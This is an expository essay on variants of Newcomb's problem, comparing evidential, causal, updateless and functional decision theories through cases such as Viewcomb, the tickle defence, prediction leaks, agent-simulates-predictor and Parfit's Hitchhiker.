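Suppose a follower of EDT knows how she will reason later. If she looks, she will take both boxes whatever she sees, and the predictor probably foresaw this. If she doesn't look, she will one-box, and the predictor probably foresaw that instead. At R = 0.99, not looking is therefore worth $990,000 to her and looking is worth $11,000, the same values EDT assigns to one-boxing and two-boxing in the standard problem. She would pay up to the difference, (2R - 1)M - k, to avoid looking. That is $979,000, or $799,000 at Wells's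 figure of R = 0.9. If she paid $979,000, she would come out $21,000 ahead 99% of the time and lose $979,000 the other 1%, for an average gain of $11,000, the same as if she had looked.

A follower of CDT pays nothing, because she will take both boxes either way. She also thinks the evidentialist loses more than the fee, since looking would have led the evidentialist to take the extra thousand.

Paying to avoid free information seems odd, and a theorem of the statistician I. J. Good helps explain why. Good showed in 1967 that it is always rational to gather more evidence before deciding if the cost is negligible. Roughly, at worst you do what you would have done anyway. The theorem fails for EDT here because the agent's decision to look is itself evidence about the large box. The probability that the box is full is 0.01 given that she looks and 0.99 given that she pays the fee. She also can't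 plan to look and then ignore what she sees, since she knows that after looking she will prefer to take both boxes.

If she could bind herself in advance to one-box after looking, under EDT she should do so and avoid paying the fee. Wells finds this worrying too, because she would be committing herself to a choice that will be irrational by EDT's standards once she has looked, even though she expects to stay rational, forget nothing and keep the same values. When CDT favours an early commitment to one-boxing, the commitment helps to fill the box, but in Viewcomb the box is already full or empty when she commits.

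Wells nevertheless denies that Viewcomb refutes EDT by itself. If the fee is small, followers of EDT still leave with far more money on average than followers of CDT. He thinks a fair test should give everyone the same chance of a good box, and he designed Newcomb Coin Toss to do this.

A fair coin decides whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000. You must take the box, either for free or by paying $3,000, which gains you nothing extra. After the coin toss, a predictor who is 99% reliable forecasts whether you will pay the $3,000, and sets a light. The predictor turns the light on if the box holds the cheque and you are expected to take it for free, and leaves the light off if the box holds the invoice and you are expected to pay the $3,000. In the other two cases, the predictor tosses another coin to set the light. You can look at the light for free, or pay $2,000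 to decide without seeing it.

Wells calculates these approximate values for a follower of EDT, leaving out the $2,000 fee:

| What she knows | Pay $3,000 for the box | Take the box for free |
|---|---|---|
| Has not seen the light | -$2,000 | $1,000 |
| Light is on | $2,900 | $2,700 |
| Light is off | -$3,700 | -$3,900 |

Once she has seen the light, paying becomes good news. If the light is on, the box must hold the cheque if the predictor expected her to pay, but there is a one-in-three chance that it holds the invoice if the predictor expected her to take the box for free. Paying therefore raises her probability of a cheque by about 0.32. A cheque is worth $10,000 more than an invoice, so the news is worth about $3,200, slightly more than the price. The calculation works the same way when the light is off.

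So she knows that she will waste $3,000 if she looks, and she pays $2,000 to avoid it. She loses an average of $1,000 a round. A follower of CDT with the same coin and the same chance of a cheque looks at the light, takes the box for free whatever it shows, and gains an average of $1,000 a round.

One objection is that the evidentialist loses only because she can't bind herself to look and then take the box for free. Wells answers that the follower of CDT can't bind herself either and still does better, so this inability can't explain the difference between them.

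Ahmed replies in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2020) that Wells has not described a single decision problem in which Wells's claim is true. He argues that the example yields four possible problems, and that followers of EDT do at least as well as followers of CDT in each. Weatherson explains the complaint in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (2024). At the first stage, the evidentialist and the causalist each expect to use their own theory later, so they have different evidence about what will happen next and aren't facing the same choice.

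Weatherson doubts that Ahmed can use this reply. In the standard problem, the evidentialist believes that her large box is probably full, while the causalist believes that hers is probably empty. If different expectations about one's own choice make a comparison of winnings unfair, then comparing the winnings of one-boxers and two-boxers is also unfair. This objection seems right, at least against anyone who argues for EDT from those average winnings. An evidentialist who never relied on winnings could accept Ahmed's reply, but would still have to defend paying $2,000 not to see a light.

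### The argument from winnings

Wells restates the one-boxers' taunt, "why ain'cha rich?", as an inference to the best explanation. People who follow EDT in Newcomb's problem end up richer on average than people who follow CDT, and the best explanation for this is that EDT gives better advice.

He rejects the inference using a variant with the same payoffs. An observer puts the million in the large box if you have blue eyes. You know the colour of your own eyes, so everyone should take both boxes. Suppose blue-eyed people happen to take only the large one. They will be much richer than everyone else, but they give up $1,000 each time, and their wealth comes from the observer's preference for blue eyes. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem scans your brain for a feature that one-boxers tend to have, a causalist can explain the one-boxers' wealth in the same way.

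This supports Lewis's reply that "riches were reserved for the irrational", but Bourne and Caddick Bourne point out that evidentialists can make the same reply. A causalist may ask a one-boxer with a million why she isn't richer still, since she could have taken another $1,000. She can answer that the full $1,001,000 is reserved for irrational people, who seldom get it, but her answer, like Lewis's, will satisfy only the side that gives it.

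Lewis's reply leaves out a difference between the blue-eyes case and Newcomb's problem. Your choice in Newcomb's problem is evidence about the forecast, but your choice in the blue-eyes case gives you no new evidence about your eye colour. EDT therefore recommends two-boxing in the blue-eyes case, and its defenders can agree with Wells about it. The example does establish that high average winnings are not enough to show that a choice was rational.

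Followers of EDT face the same taunt when the boxes are visible, even in Viewcomb, where they can pay not to look. Someone who looks inside the large box and one-boxes whatever she sees averages $990,000 when R = 0.99. A follower of EDT averages that amount minus the fee for not looking. Wells calls the theory she follows insane, and both CDT and EDT condemn her choice. But an evidentialist who dismisses her winnings because the predictor was rewarding irrational people is giving Lewis's reply.

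Ahmed replies that only foreseeable winnings count. This would protect EDT here, but one objection is that it presupposes EDT. Wells makes a similar point about arguments from expected returns, since an act's expected return is the same thing as its evidential value.

Weatherson adds a case in which a version of CDT earns more than EDT. He thinks this case avoids Ahmed's complaint about Wells. You see how a fair coin lands, but a demon doesn't. You then announce Up or Down, and the demon, which has already predicted your strategy, guesses how the coin landed. Your payoffs depend on the coin, your announcement and the guess. Every theory implies that you should announce Up if the coin lands heads.

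After tails, EDT recommends announcing Down, because the demon has almost certainly foreseen this and you will get 44 units, the most you can get at that point. But if you announce Up after heads and Down after tails, the demon can infer from your announcement how the coin landed. You get 40 after heads and 44 after tails, an average of 42. A causal theory by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow recommends Up after tails as well. The demon then has to guess at random, and the four equally likely payoffs are 40, 400, 40 and 28, which average 127.

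The result depends mostly on the payoff of 400, which you can receive only if the coin lands heads. If that payoff were below 60 (but above zero), the follower of EDT would be the richer of the two. Neither theory's advice would change, and they would still disagree only about the choice after tails, where the 400 was never available. Weatherson concludes that average winnings measure which theory it would have been best to adopt in advance. Neither EDT nor Gallow's theory is meant to answer that question, so he thinks evidentialists can't coherently use the argument against causalists. He leaves open whether it may be used by people who do judge a way of deciding by how good it would be to adopt in advance.

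### Knowing your own choice or winnings in advance

When you look into the box, you learn what the predictor expected, but your own choice remains open. News about your future can reveal that choice. The four possible payoffs are all different, so anyone who tells you exactly how much you will win also tells you what you will choose. If a seer says that you will leave with $1,000,000, and you are certain that she is right, you know that you will one-box. If she says only that you will leave with at least a million, you learn that the large box is full but not what you will do. CDT and EDT then both recommend taking the thousand as well, just as if you had seen the money.

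Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, discusses foreknowledge of a chance event. God offers you a free bet on a fair coin, which pays $100 if you bet on heads and win, or $50 if you bet on tails and win. Satan, whom you trust, then tells you that when you bet, the coin lands tails about 99% of the time. If you go by the coin's objective chances, heads is worth an expected $50 and tails $25, but if you go by what Satan told you, heads is worth $1 and tails $49.50.

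Lewis held that foreknowledge of this sort, if you really had it, should override what you know about the chances, which favours betting on tails. But if you may also decline to bet, Satan's figure of 99% applies only if you bet, and Lewis's version of CDT excludes probabilities that depend on your act in this way. Price concludes that Lewis's theory would then go back to treating heads and tails as equally likely, and so recommend heads. Yet the bet is free and nobody would turn it down, so it is hard to see why being allowed to decline should change which side you back.

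This result depends on what you believe about your own choice. If you think it more than about 34% likely that you will bet, your overall probability for heads is already below one third, and CDT recommends tails without using conditional probabilities. Price's objection is strongest if people assign no probabilities to their own acts while deliberating, an assumption he accepts but many causal decision theorists do not. Lewis himself said his theory wasn't meant to cover such cases.

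Price's own solution ties causation to the evidence that should guide an agent. If one-boxing is good evidence of a full box from the chooser's point of view, he would say that the contents causally depend on the choice, so a causal decision theorist should one-box too. He applies this only to the more supernatural versions of the problem and sides with two-boxers in realistic ones.

According to Bourne and Caddick Bourne, Nikk Effingham defends a similar conclusion about time travel. In the example, your friend's future self appears, dying of radiation sickness, and tells you that a nuclear war will kill everyone. Nobody can change what happens, but the friend's report might be mistaken. You could trick your friend into believing there had been a war, poison him with polonium and send him back in time to tell you about it. Everything you saw would then have happened without a war. Effingham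 thinks this would be rational, and that CDT and EDT agree about it.

Bourne and Caddick Bourne reject both proposals. They think a causalist can consistently keep two-boxing in cases of time travel and foreknowledge, and that missing out on the money makes her look absurd without making her irrational. Even if Effingham is right about his own case, that case is a poor guide to the transparent box. Your friend's testimony comes from a journey you may yet arrange, so what you do now can help determine whether it was evidence of a war. But the million you see in the box is there because of a forecast the predictor has already made, and on the ordinary view of causation nothing you do now can affect that forecast.

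## Knowing how the predictor works, or part of what it knew

Someone who can't see into the large box may still know something about how the predictor filled it. She may know what questions it asked her or which group it put her in, or she may have heard a rumour about the result. None of this affects what CDT recommends, which is to take both boxes however likely the large one is to be full. It can change what EDT recommends, because EDT uses everything the chooser knows.

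### Why EDT needs the accuracy to apply to you

Under EDT, one-boxing was worth RM because the predictor is right about one-boxers with probability R. An outside observer could estimate R by counting past successes. But EDT requires your own probability that the predictor is right about you, given your act and everything else you know. Neal's independence condition connects the two. If C means that the prediction is correct and B is everything you know, the condition is

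P(C | you one-box, B) = P(C | you two-box, B) = R.

B includes facts that probably don't matter, such as that you live in Paris, and facts that might matter, such as that you hated your decision theory course or that you lean towards one box but want to think more.

If the condition fails, you have to use your own figures. Let a₁ be your probability that the prediction is correct if you one-box, and a₂ your probability that it is correct if you two-box. One-boxing is then worth a₁M and two-boxing is worth k + (1 - a₂)M, so EDT favours one-boxing when

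a₁ + a₂ > 1 + k/M,

which is 1.001 with the usual sums. This is a much weaker requirement than Neal's condition. You could think that the predictor is right about you 60% of the time if you one-box and only 50% if you two-box, and EDT would still tell you to one-box. It stops doing so if you learn something that makes your act irrelevant to the contents of the box. If the box is full with probability p whatever you do, then a₁ = p and a₂ = 1 - p, which add up to exactly 1.

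### A predictor that sorts people into categories

Neal describes a predictor that could exist today. It sorts people by facts such as birthplace, height, brain volume and whether they have studied philosophy, then predicts their choices from how often people in the same category took one box in earlier trials. Collecting this data would take some deceit, because the experimenters would have to convince their trial subjects that the predictor was already accurate, then adjust the accuracy they claimed until it matched what the data could support.

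The predictor has to be equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers, so it can't simply predict the more common choice in each category. In one of Neal's examples, 80% of people belong to a category in which 5% take one box, and the other 20% belong to a category in which 55% do. If the predictor expected two-boxing from everyone in the larger category and one-boxing from everyone in the smaller, it would correctly predict the choices of 73.3% of one-boxers and 89.4% of two-boxers. It can equalize these rates by predicting one-boxing for everyone in the smaller category and for a random 13.9% of people in the larger. It then correctly predicts the choices of 77.0% of each group.

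Suppose a participant knows all these figures but not her own category, which is plausible if the categories depend on brain volume or a gene. One-boxers from the smaller category make up 11% of all participants, and one-boxers from the larger category make up 4%. So if she one-boxes, she is in the smaller category with probability 11/15, and the probability that her box is full is 0.733 × 1 + 0.267 × 0.139 = 0.770. If she two-boxes, she is probably in the larger category, and the probability that her box is full is 0.230. The condition holds exactly, and EDT favours one-boxing, with an expected payoff of $770,000 against $231,000 for two-boxing.

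Now suppose that she finds out her category. If it is the smaller one, her box is certainly full. If it is the larger one, her box is full with probability 0.139. The predictor used only her category and a random draw, so her choice gives her no further evidence about the prediction. EDT now recommends taking both boxes, even in the larger category, where she is still unsure whether the box is full.

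She might instead know her category and its size but not how people in it tend to choose. Her own choice is then evidence of how they choose. If she considers herself typical and takes one box, one-boxing is probably common in her category, and the predictor will have known this. Neal calculates what she should believe when R = 0.7, there are two categories, and she starts with no idea how common one-boxing is in either. If the categories are the same size, her probability that the prediction is correct is exactly 0.7. If they contain 80% and 20% of people, it is about 0.717 if she is in the larger and 0.631 if she is in the smaller. The condition also holds if she doesn't know the sizes and has no reason to think either category is larger. In general, the condition still holds when she knows her category, as long as she knows nothing that distinguishes it from the others.

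Prior opinions about how people choose can cause larger departures. In one of Neal's cases, the participant is in the smaller category and expects two-boxing to be more common than one-boxing in both categories, though less common in her own than in the other. Her probability that the prediction is correct is 0.769 if she one-boxes and 0.287 if she two-boxes. This violates the condition, but the two figures add up to 1.056, so EDT still favours one-boxing by about $55,000.

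You also know things about yourself that the predictor doesn't, for example that you grew up with unusual religious beliefs or have just thought of a clever new argument for taking both boxes. Neal models this by adding a trait that you know about and the predictor ignores. If you know that only one person in five shares your trait, your probability that the prediction is correct falls from 0.7 to about 0.56, but it stays at 0.7 if you have no idea whether the trait is common or rare.

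Real people know a vast amount about themselves, and Neal accepts that the condition is hard to guarantee in practice. The predictor can help by keeping its categories secret, or by making them so narrow that a generally unusual trait may be common within them. Neal thinks it is enough for his purposes that we can easily imagine a case that meets the condition, and he thinks you should take both boxes in that case.

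### The philosophy student

Viger and colleagues begin their defence of one-boxing with a game show. An oracle called Cassandra, who is right 99% of the time, has interviewed two contestants. The first takes one box and wins the million. The second is a graduate student in philosophy, whose classmates scoff at the first contestant for leaving $1,000 behind. Cassandra asked the student only whether she was a graduate student in philosophy. The student takes both boxes, finds the large one empty, and tells herself that she would have left with nothing if she had taken only that box.

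Neal points out that this isn't a Newcomb problem. The student knows the only question Cassandra asked, and she knows from her classmates' reaction what philosophy students do. So she can work out before she chooses that the large box is empty. She is in much the same position as someone who can see inside it, and she should take the thousand according to both CDT and EDT.

(Real philosophers are less predictable. The PhilPapers Survey found them so divided that nobody could be 99% accurate about them by asking only whether they were philosophers.)

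Neal tries to repair the example by supposing that the student has just started her course and doesn't know what other philosophy students think. Her choice is then evidence of what they usually do, and so of what Cassandra predicted. But he also supposes that she used to be a military intelligence officer. If she thinks this makes her an unusual philosophy student, Cassandra's record with the others may be weak evidence about her own case.

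The example is also awkward for the argument Viger and colleagues go on to make. They think a player's psychological make-up is a common cause of her choice and the box's contents, so a rational player can't treat the two as independent. They compare the choice to the follow-through of a golf swing. The ball has gone by then, but a golfer who means to stop her swing early will hit it badly.

This comparison works only if the predictor responds to the player's make-up, as the ball responds to the swing. In the story, Cassandra responded only to the fact that the contestant was studying philosophy. A philosophy student whose whole character inclined her to take one box would also have found the large box empty.

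### When everyone gets the same prediction

You can know exactly how the predictor works and still satisfy the condition. In what Neal calls the impersonal Newcomb problem, the predictor fills everyone's large box if most people in the population would one-box and leaves it empty if most would two-box. You learn that 80% of the population would make the same choice, but not which one.

If you consider yourself typical and began with no idea which way the majority goes, you should think your choice matches the majority's with probability 0.8. Under EDT, one-boxing is therefore worth $800,000 and two-boxing $201,000. But since everyone in the population gets the same large box, the two-boxers leave with $1,000 more than the one-boxers.

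One-boxers in this problem therefore can't ask the two-boxers around them, "Why aren't you rich?" They end up richer only if we pool several populations, because most one-boxers live in populations where the boxes are full. Neal thinks two-boxing is clearly right here, and that this should make it easier to accept in the standard problem. An evidentialist can reply that you don't know which sort of population you live in, and that your choice is evidence about it. A popular argument for one-boxing fails in this example, but the EDT calculation doesn't depend on that argument.

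### What introspection may already tell you

Ellery Eells argued in the early 1980s that people already know enough about themselves for EDT to recommend taking both boxes, even if nobody tells them their category. Philosophers call this the tickle defence. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan, 2023) gives the example behind the name, in which you feel a tickle in your left little finger exactly when the million is in the box. Once you have noticed whether you feel it, your choice gives you no further evidence about the contents. Real choosers don't get such a tickle, but Eells thought that knowing your own beliefs and desires would have the same effect.

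The usual illustration is an imaginary gene that causes both lung cancer and a liking for cigarettes, in a world where smoking itself doesn't cause cancer. Smoking is evidence that you have the gene, so a simple application of EDT tells you not to smoke, although this can't protect you. Eells assumed that the gene could affect your choice only through your beliefs and desires. If T is a complete description of these, then

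P(you smoke | T, gene) = P(you smoke | T, no gene).

Probabilistic independence works in both directions, so if you know T, smoking is no evidence of the gene:

P(gene | T, you smoke) = P(gene | T, you don't smoke).

You got the bad news when you noticed that you wanted a cigarette. Smoking it is no further evidence, so you may as well smoke. Similarly, suppose the predictor relied on something that affects your choice only through your beliefs and desires. If you know what those beliefs and desires are, your choice is no further evidence about the large box, and EDT recommends taking both boxes.

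According to Neal, Ahmed applied this idea to an experiment by the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky. In 1992 they told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choice in a Newcomb problem from their earlier answers, and 65% of them took one box. Ahmed suspected that the subjects thought the program had detected their initial inclinations. The subjects could tell what their own inclinations were, so EDT would have advised them to take both boxes. The program didn't exist, and Neal sees little reason to think the subjects believed this about it.

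One complaint about the tickle defence is that it avoids the problem. If nobody who knows her own mind can face a Newcomb problem, then EDT and CDT never disagree, and we learn nothing about which is correct. *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem* (2009) makes this complaint and describes a quantum experiment that the defence doesn't cover. On some interpretations of quantum mechanics, hidden variables determine the results of the experiment, and an agent can't find out their values even in principle, so introspection wouldn't reveal this kind of common cause.

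Another difficulty is that people seldom fully know their own beliefs and desires. Later versions of the defence try to explain how someone could gain this knowledge by deliberating. In a model by the philosopher Brian Skyrms, you start with a probability that you will choose each act and gradually shift towards the one that looks better. As you become more inclined to one-box, you become more confident that the large box is full, and taking both starts to look attractive. Khan examines Simon Huttegger's development of this model and finds that it always leads a follower of EDT to take both boxes, however the details are filled in.

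The details do matter in a problem called Death in Damascus. Death has predicted which of two cities a traveller will be in tomorrow and will be waiting there, so whichever city she leans towards, the other looks safer. Khan shows that EDT and CDT can still disagree in this case unless we add questionable assumptions. So even if the defence succeeds in Newcomb's problem, it doesn't show that the two theories always agree.

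Neal objects to Eells's assumption that a common cause can affect choices only through beliefs and desires, since it could also affect the rule people use to decide. He imagines that everyone wants to smoke, wants even more to avoid cancer, and knows that smoking is correlated with cancer but doesn't cause it. If some people smoke and others don't, they must be using different rules. A gene that caused cancer and also made people more likely to follow CDT would explain the correlation without anyone feeling a tickle before choosing. Newcomb's problem resembles this case because everyone has the same relevant beliefs and the same desire for money.

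Eells had considered this possibility and rejected it. In a passage Khan quotes, he says a rational agent will think the causes of his rationality, such as his training and genes, have an "overwhelming" influence on the rule he follows. Ahmed rejected it for a different reason. Any realistic gene for smoking would also affect people who had never heard of the correlation. CDT and EDT give those people the same advice, so the gene can't be working through their choice between the theories.

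Neal answers Ahmed by stipulating that everyone has heard of the correlation. He answers Eells by pointing out that careful people have disagreed about Newcomb's problem for decades, so many of them must be mistaken about which rule is rational. This reply to Eells seems good, since a predictor's success would presumably depend partly on telling apart people who reason differently.

However, Neal's reply doesn't help someone who already knows which rule she follows. If the predictor looked only at people's rules, her choice gives her no further evidence about the box, just as with the participant who knows her category. The reply works best for people who don't know which rule they will follow until they choose. Neal makes room for them by requiring that participants be free to reconsider their earlier views.

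### A leak about the result

A chooser might learn something about the prediction itself instead of the information behind it. Suppose that R = 0.9 and that an assistant who has seen the large box tells you it is empty. He is right with probability r, whether the box is full or empty. Assume also that his report depends only on the prediction. This means that, given what the predictor expected, your act and the assistant's report are independent:

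P("empty" | prediction, act) = P("empty" | prediction).

Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the large box is full after you hear "empty":

- if you one-box: R(1 - r) / [R(1 - r) + (1 - R)r]
- if you two-box: (1 - R)(1 - r) / [(1 - R)(1 - r) + Rr]

EDT favours one-boxing if the difference between these, multiplied by M, is greater than k. The expected winnings are:

| Reliability of the leak (r) | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
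|---|---|---|
| 90% | $500,000 | $13,195 |
| 99% | $83,333 | $2,121 |
| 99.9% | $8,929 | $1,111 |
| 99.99% | $899 | $1,011 |

Under EDT, the two acts are equally good when r is about 99.989%, so you should take the thousand only if the assistant is wrong less than about once in 8,900 times.

For example, suppose the leak is 99% reliable. If you one-box after hearing "empty", either the predictor was wrong about you or the assistant was wrong about the box. The predictor makes mistakes more often, so the box is probably empty, but there is a 1 in 12 chance that it is full. If you two-box, both sources suggest that the box is empty, and the chance that it is full is only about 1 in 900. The chance of getting the million is therefore about 8 percentage points higher if you one-box, and that difference is worth far more than the $1,000 you would gain by two-boxing.

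When r is close to 1, EDT recommends two-boxing only if the leak's error rate is below roughly

(k/M) × R(1 - R) / (2R - 1).

A more accurate predictor therefore makes it harder for the assistant's report to change what EDT recommends. At R = 0.99, the assistant would have to be wrong less than about once in 100,000 times to change it. The threshold is the same if he says "full", because the difference between the two probabilities is the same. As long as his error rate is above the threshold, a follower of EDT takes one box whatever the assistant says.

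The independence assumption would fail if the assistant also studied your face and let his guess about your choice affect his report, or if people changed their minds because of the report. Suppose most people who were going to one-box take both boxes once they hear "empty". Those who still one-box are then a select group, and the predictor's record with ordinary one-boxers may not apply to them. A follower of EDT doesn't cause this problem herself, because she makes the same choice whichever report she hears.

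Your confidence that the box is empty is therefore a poor guide to what EDT recommends. The participant in Neal's larger category was 86% sure and should take both boxes. Someone who hears "empty" from a 99% reliable assistant may be more confident, but should take only one box. Neal's participant has learned everything about herself that the predictor used. The person with the assistant has only a slightly unreliable report of the prediction, so her choice still gives her more evidence about what is in the box.

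Neal discusses a related case by the philosopher John Pollock, in which the predictor relies on a gene. For $500 you can take a test that shows which variant you have, and therefore what is in the large box. You should take both boxes whatever the result, so Pollock concludes that you should take both without the test and save the $500.

A follower of EDT may prefer to pay for the test. Suppose the chance to take it comes after the prediction, through luck that the predictor didn't allow for, and that taking it is no evidence about which variant she has. If she would otherwise one-box, she can spend $500 on the test and then take the extra $1,000 without that choice being evidence that the million is missing. In Wells's Viewcomb, by contrast, she would have paid to avoid information, because the predictor had forecast what she would do after looking.

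Paying for the test seems irrational to Neal, because the chooser could take both boxes now. Ahmed replies that before the test, her choice is evidence of what is in the box, but afterwards it is not, so choosing before and choosing after are different problems and may have different answers. They are again disagreeing about the sure-thing principle, and the test gives neither side a new reason to change its mind.

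### Working out the prediction yourself

Some choosers can work out the prediction for themselves, without a leak. The philosophy student did this informally. In a problem called "agent simulates predictor", the chooser is a computer program with enough computing power to run the predictor's whole calculation. The predictor can't run the program in full, but it understands how the program makes decisions.

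Suppose the program calculates what the predictor expects and treats the result as a fixed fact. If the predictor expects one-boxing, one-boxing will yield $1,000,000 and two-boxing will yield $1,001,000. If the predictor expects two-boxing, the figures are $0 and $1,000. Two-boxing yields $1,000 more in either case, so the program takes both boxes.

The predictor can follow this reasoning without any detailed simulation, so it leaves the large box empty. The program then correctly calculates that the box is empty, takes both, and gets $1,000. The program could have foreseen this before it started. A program that always took one box, without calculating anything, would have won the million.

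An updateless program doesn't automatically do better. It acts on the policy that was best before it observed anything, but here it has observed nothing and has only worked out the consequences of what it already knew. If it does this before it evaluates its policies, the prediction looks fixed from the start.

*Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a game with a similar result. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets their own number in dollars. Otherwise neither gets anything. A human who knows only that her opponent is very good at predicting people writes 9. The opponent predicts this, so its best option is to write 1. The opponent is the better predictor but gets only $1, while the human gets $9.

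One possible remedy is to stop treating the computed prediction as fixed. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) suggests studying logical counterfactuals, which concern what would be true if a calculation had a different result. With a satisfactory theory of these, the program could work out what the predictor would have concluded if the program's own reasoning had led to one-boxing. But a calculation can have only one result, so it is hard to say what would follow if the result were different.

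In some formal versions, the chooser is a program, and the outcome depends on what it can prove about the predictor. Suppose both reason by searching for mathematical proofs. If the program has the stronger axioms, it can prove that the predictor's methods are sound, and so that the prediction will match its choice. It concludes that one-boxing leads to the million, and takes one box. If the predictor has the stronger axioms, the program can still compute the prediction but can't prove that it will be correct, so it takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

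Another remedy is to decide before the calculation is finished. The program could look for a short proof that one-boxing would lead to a full box, and act on it before it has run long enough to learn what the predictor concluded. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* develops this idea using a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. The program runs the inductor briefly and uses the resulting probabilities to choose a policy for responding to anything it works out later.

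At that stage the program doesn't yet know the prediction, so it can still treat its policy as evidence about what the predictor will conclude. If the predictor has enough computing power to follow this early choice, the program does best by one-boxing predictably. If the predictor fills the box whenever it is at least 95% confident that the program will one-box, the program can do slightly better by one-boxing with a probability just above 95%.

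The post calls this method "a dirty trick" because it gives no principled way to choose when the program should commit. If the program commits too early, its probabilities for mathematical statements may be wildly wrong, and it may choose a bad policy. If it waits too long, it will already have worked out the prediction and will take both boxes.

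## Choosing a policy before looking

In the last example, the program does best if it chooses a policy before it works out what the predictor concluded. Updateless decision theory extends this advice to everything an agent might learn, including what she sees in the large box.

### The rule, and when it matters

Let w stand for a possible state of the world, described by facts that don't depend on your policy, such as how a coin lands or whether the predictor makes a mistake. Each state has a prior probability P(w). For a policy π, U(π, w) is what someone with that policy ends up with in w. The updateless rule is:

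1. Find the policy π* with the highest value of Σ P(w) × U(π, w), summing over all the states.
2. On observing x, perform the act π*(x).

By contrast, an agent who updates observes x first and replaces P(w) with P(w | x), which removes every state that x rules out. She then chooses the act with the highest expected value over the remaining states.

The two procedures usually lead to the same act. Suppose your policy has no effect on what you observe, and what you would do on observing x matters only in states where you do observe x. The sum in step 1 then splits into one part for each observation, and you can maximise each part on its own. Updating on x multiplies every term in the part for x by 1/P(x), which doesn't change which act is best. The procedures can lead to different acts only if what you would do on observing x also affects what you observe or what happens in states where you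 don't observe x. A predictor can make this happen, because your response to a full box can help determine whether you see one.

*Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009) gives an example in which choosing a policy at the start and updating on each observation lead to the same predictions. A program predicts the colours of balls drawn without replacement from an urn of five red and five white balls. It scores better the more probability it gave to the colour that came up. The policy with the best average score gives red a probability equal to the fraction of remaining balls that are red, which is 1/2 at first, 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after two. A person who updated after each draw would give the same probabilities, but the program only follows the policy that was best at the start.

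An updateless agent still uses evidence to decide which entry of her policy applies, but she also counts the effects of that entry in states that the evidence has ruled out. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) imagines that you used to think you preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but have since tasted both and found that you prefer hummus. He objects that judging by your prior would lead you to choose avocado. Abram Demski, who defends updateless theories in the comments on the post, answers the objection by pointing out that "eat whichever I turn out to like" had a higher prior value than "eat avocado whatever happens".

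### Where the rule came from

Cooper and colleagues credit David Gauthier (1989) and Christopher Meacham (2010) with evaluating acts by what the agent would have wanted to commit to earlier. Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* starts with cases in which people who follow standard decision theory make a series of choices that ends in disaster, but only if they can't bind themselves to a plan. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, who devised the cases, argued that they don't count against the theory. Meacham argues that this defence has surprising implications for other debates and suggests rejecting it. If he is right, a follower of EDT who sees the million and wishes she had bound herself to leave the thousand can't simply blame her inability to bind herself.

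Dai arrived at a similar idea by thinking about computer programs, and published it in August 2009 on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. In his account, the agent is an algorithm that receives its memories and observations as input and returns a decision. The world is a larger program that runs this algorithm, perhaps in several places, and may contain a predictor that works out what the algorithm would return. The agent compares how the larger program would run under each output the algorithm could give.

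Dai's original version chose the output for one input at a time. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out a revised version in which the algorithm does all its choosing before it receives any input. For every function f from inputs to outputs, it calculates

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E),

where E is a possible history and M(f, E) is the weight that the algorithm gives to E on the supposition that it implements f. It then keeps the best function and simply looks up what to do.

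The revision matters in the transparent-box problem under the strict rule, where the predictor fills the large box only for people who would one-box whatever they saw. Suppose the predictor is 99% accurate and you currently expect to take both boxes in either case. Your average is $11,000. It would fall to $10,990 if you changed only your response to a full box, and to $10,010 if you changed only your response to an empty one. If you considered one response at a time, you might therefore keep taking both boxes, even though changing both responses together would raise your average to $990,000.

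*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) presents a closely related theory, FDT. A follower of FDT regards her decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would lead to the best results. A good predictor's forecast depends on the same function, so when she imagines deciding differently, she imagines a different forecast too. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence. They compare the chooser and the predictor to two working calculators that agree when they add the same numbers, although neither influences the other.

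The formula in their paper selects an act for one observation at a time, although they say they prefer a version that selects whole policies. They expect the difference to matter in some problems with several agents, but not in the problems they discuss. It also matters under the strict rule, which involves only one agent.

FDT replaced Yudkowsky's earlier timeless decision theory. That theory also treats a choice as the output of a computation that a predictor may reproduce, but it updates on the agent's observations before comparing acts. In FDT, an observation only determines which output the agent is choosing, such as its response to a full box or to an empty one, and states that the observation rules out still count in the comparison.

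### The visible million and the hitchhiker

Yudkowsky and Soares apply FDT to a visible million under Drescher's rule, with a 99% accurate predictor. Under FDT, the value of each response to a full box is the average winnings of people who would respond that way. One-boxing is therefore better by at least $979,010, whatever you would do if you saw an empty box. A follower of FDT who sees a full box believes it is full, but she takes only that box because she would probably have found it empty if her response to a full box were to take both.

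Yudkowsky and Soares, like Arbital, compare this problem to Parfit's Hitchhiker. In their version, a driver offers to take you from the desert to the city for $1,000, which you would pay on arrival. She can't force you to pay, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. Being left in the desert would be as bad as losing $1,000,000. Once you are in the city, paying gains you nothing, so followers of CDT and EDT keep the money. They can foresee this in the desert, so they can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver usually leaves them there.

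Someone whose policy is to pay loses $1,000 in 99% of cases and her life in the other 1%, for an average loss of $10,990. If her policy is to refuse, she is left behind 99% of the time, for an average loss of $990,000. The difference is $979,010, the same as the difference between matching the box and always two-boxing in the transparent-box problem.

Many people nevertheless want to pay the driver and take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the framing is responsible, since death is the vivid detail in one story and cash in the other. They also mention that refusing to pay betrays someone who saved your life. CDT can accommodate this second explanation, because paying can be the best act by its own standards if you care about gratitude or keeping your word. The comparison with the boxes holds only for a hitchhiker who cares about nothing but money and survival, and it is less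 obvious that such a person has a reason to pay.

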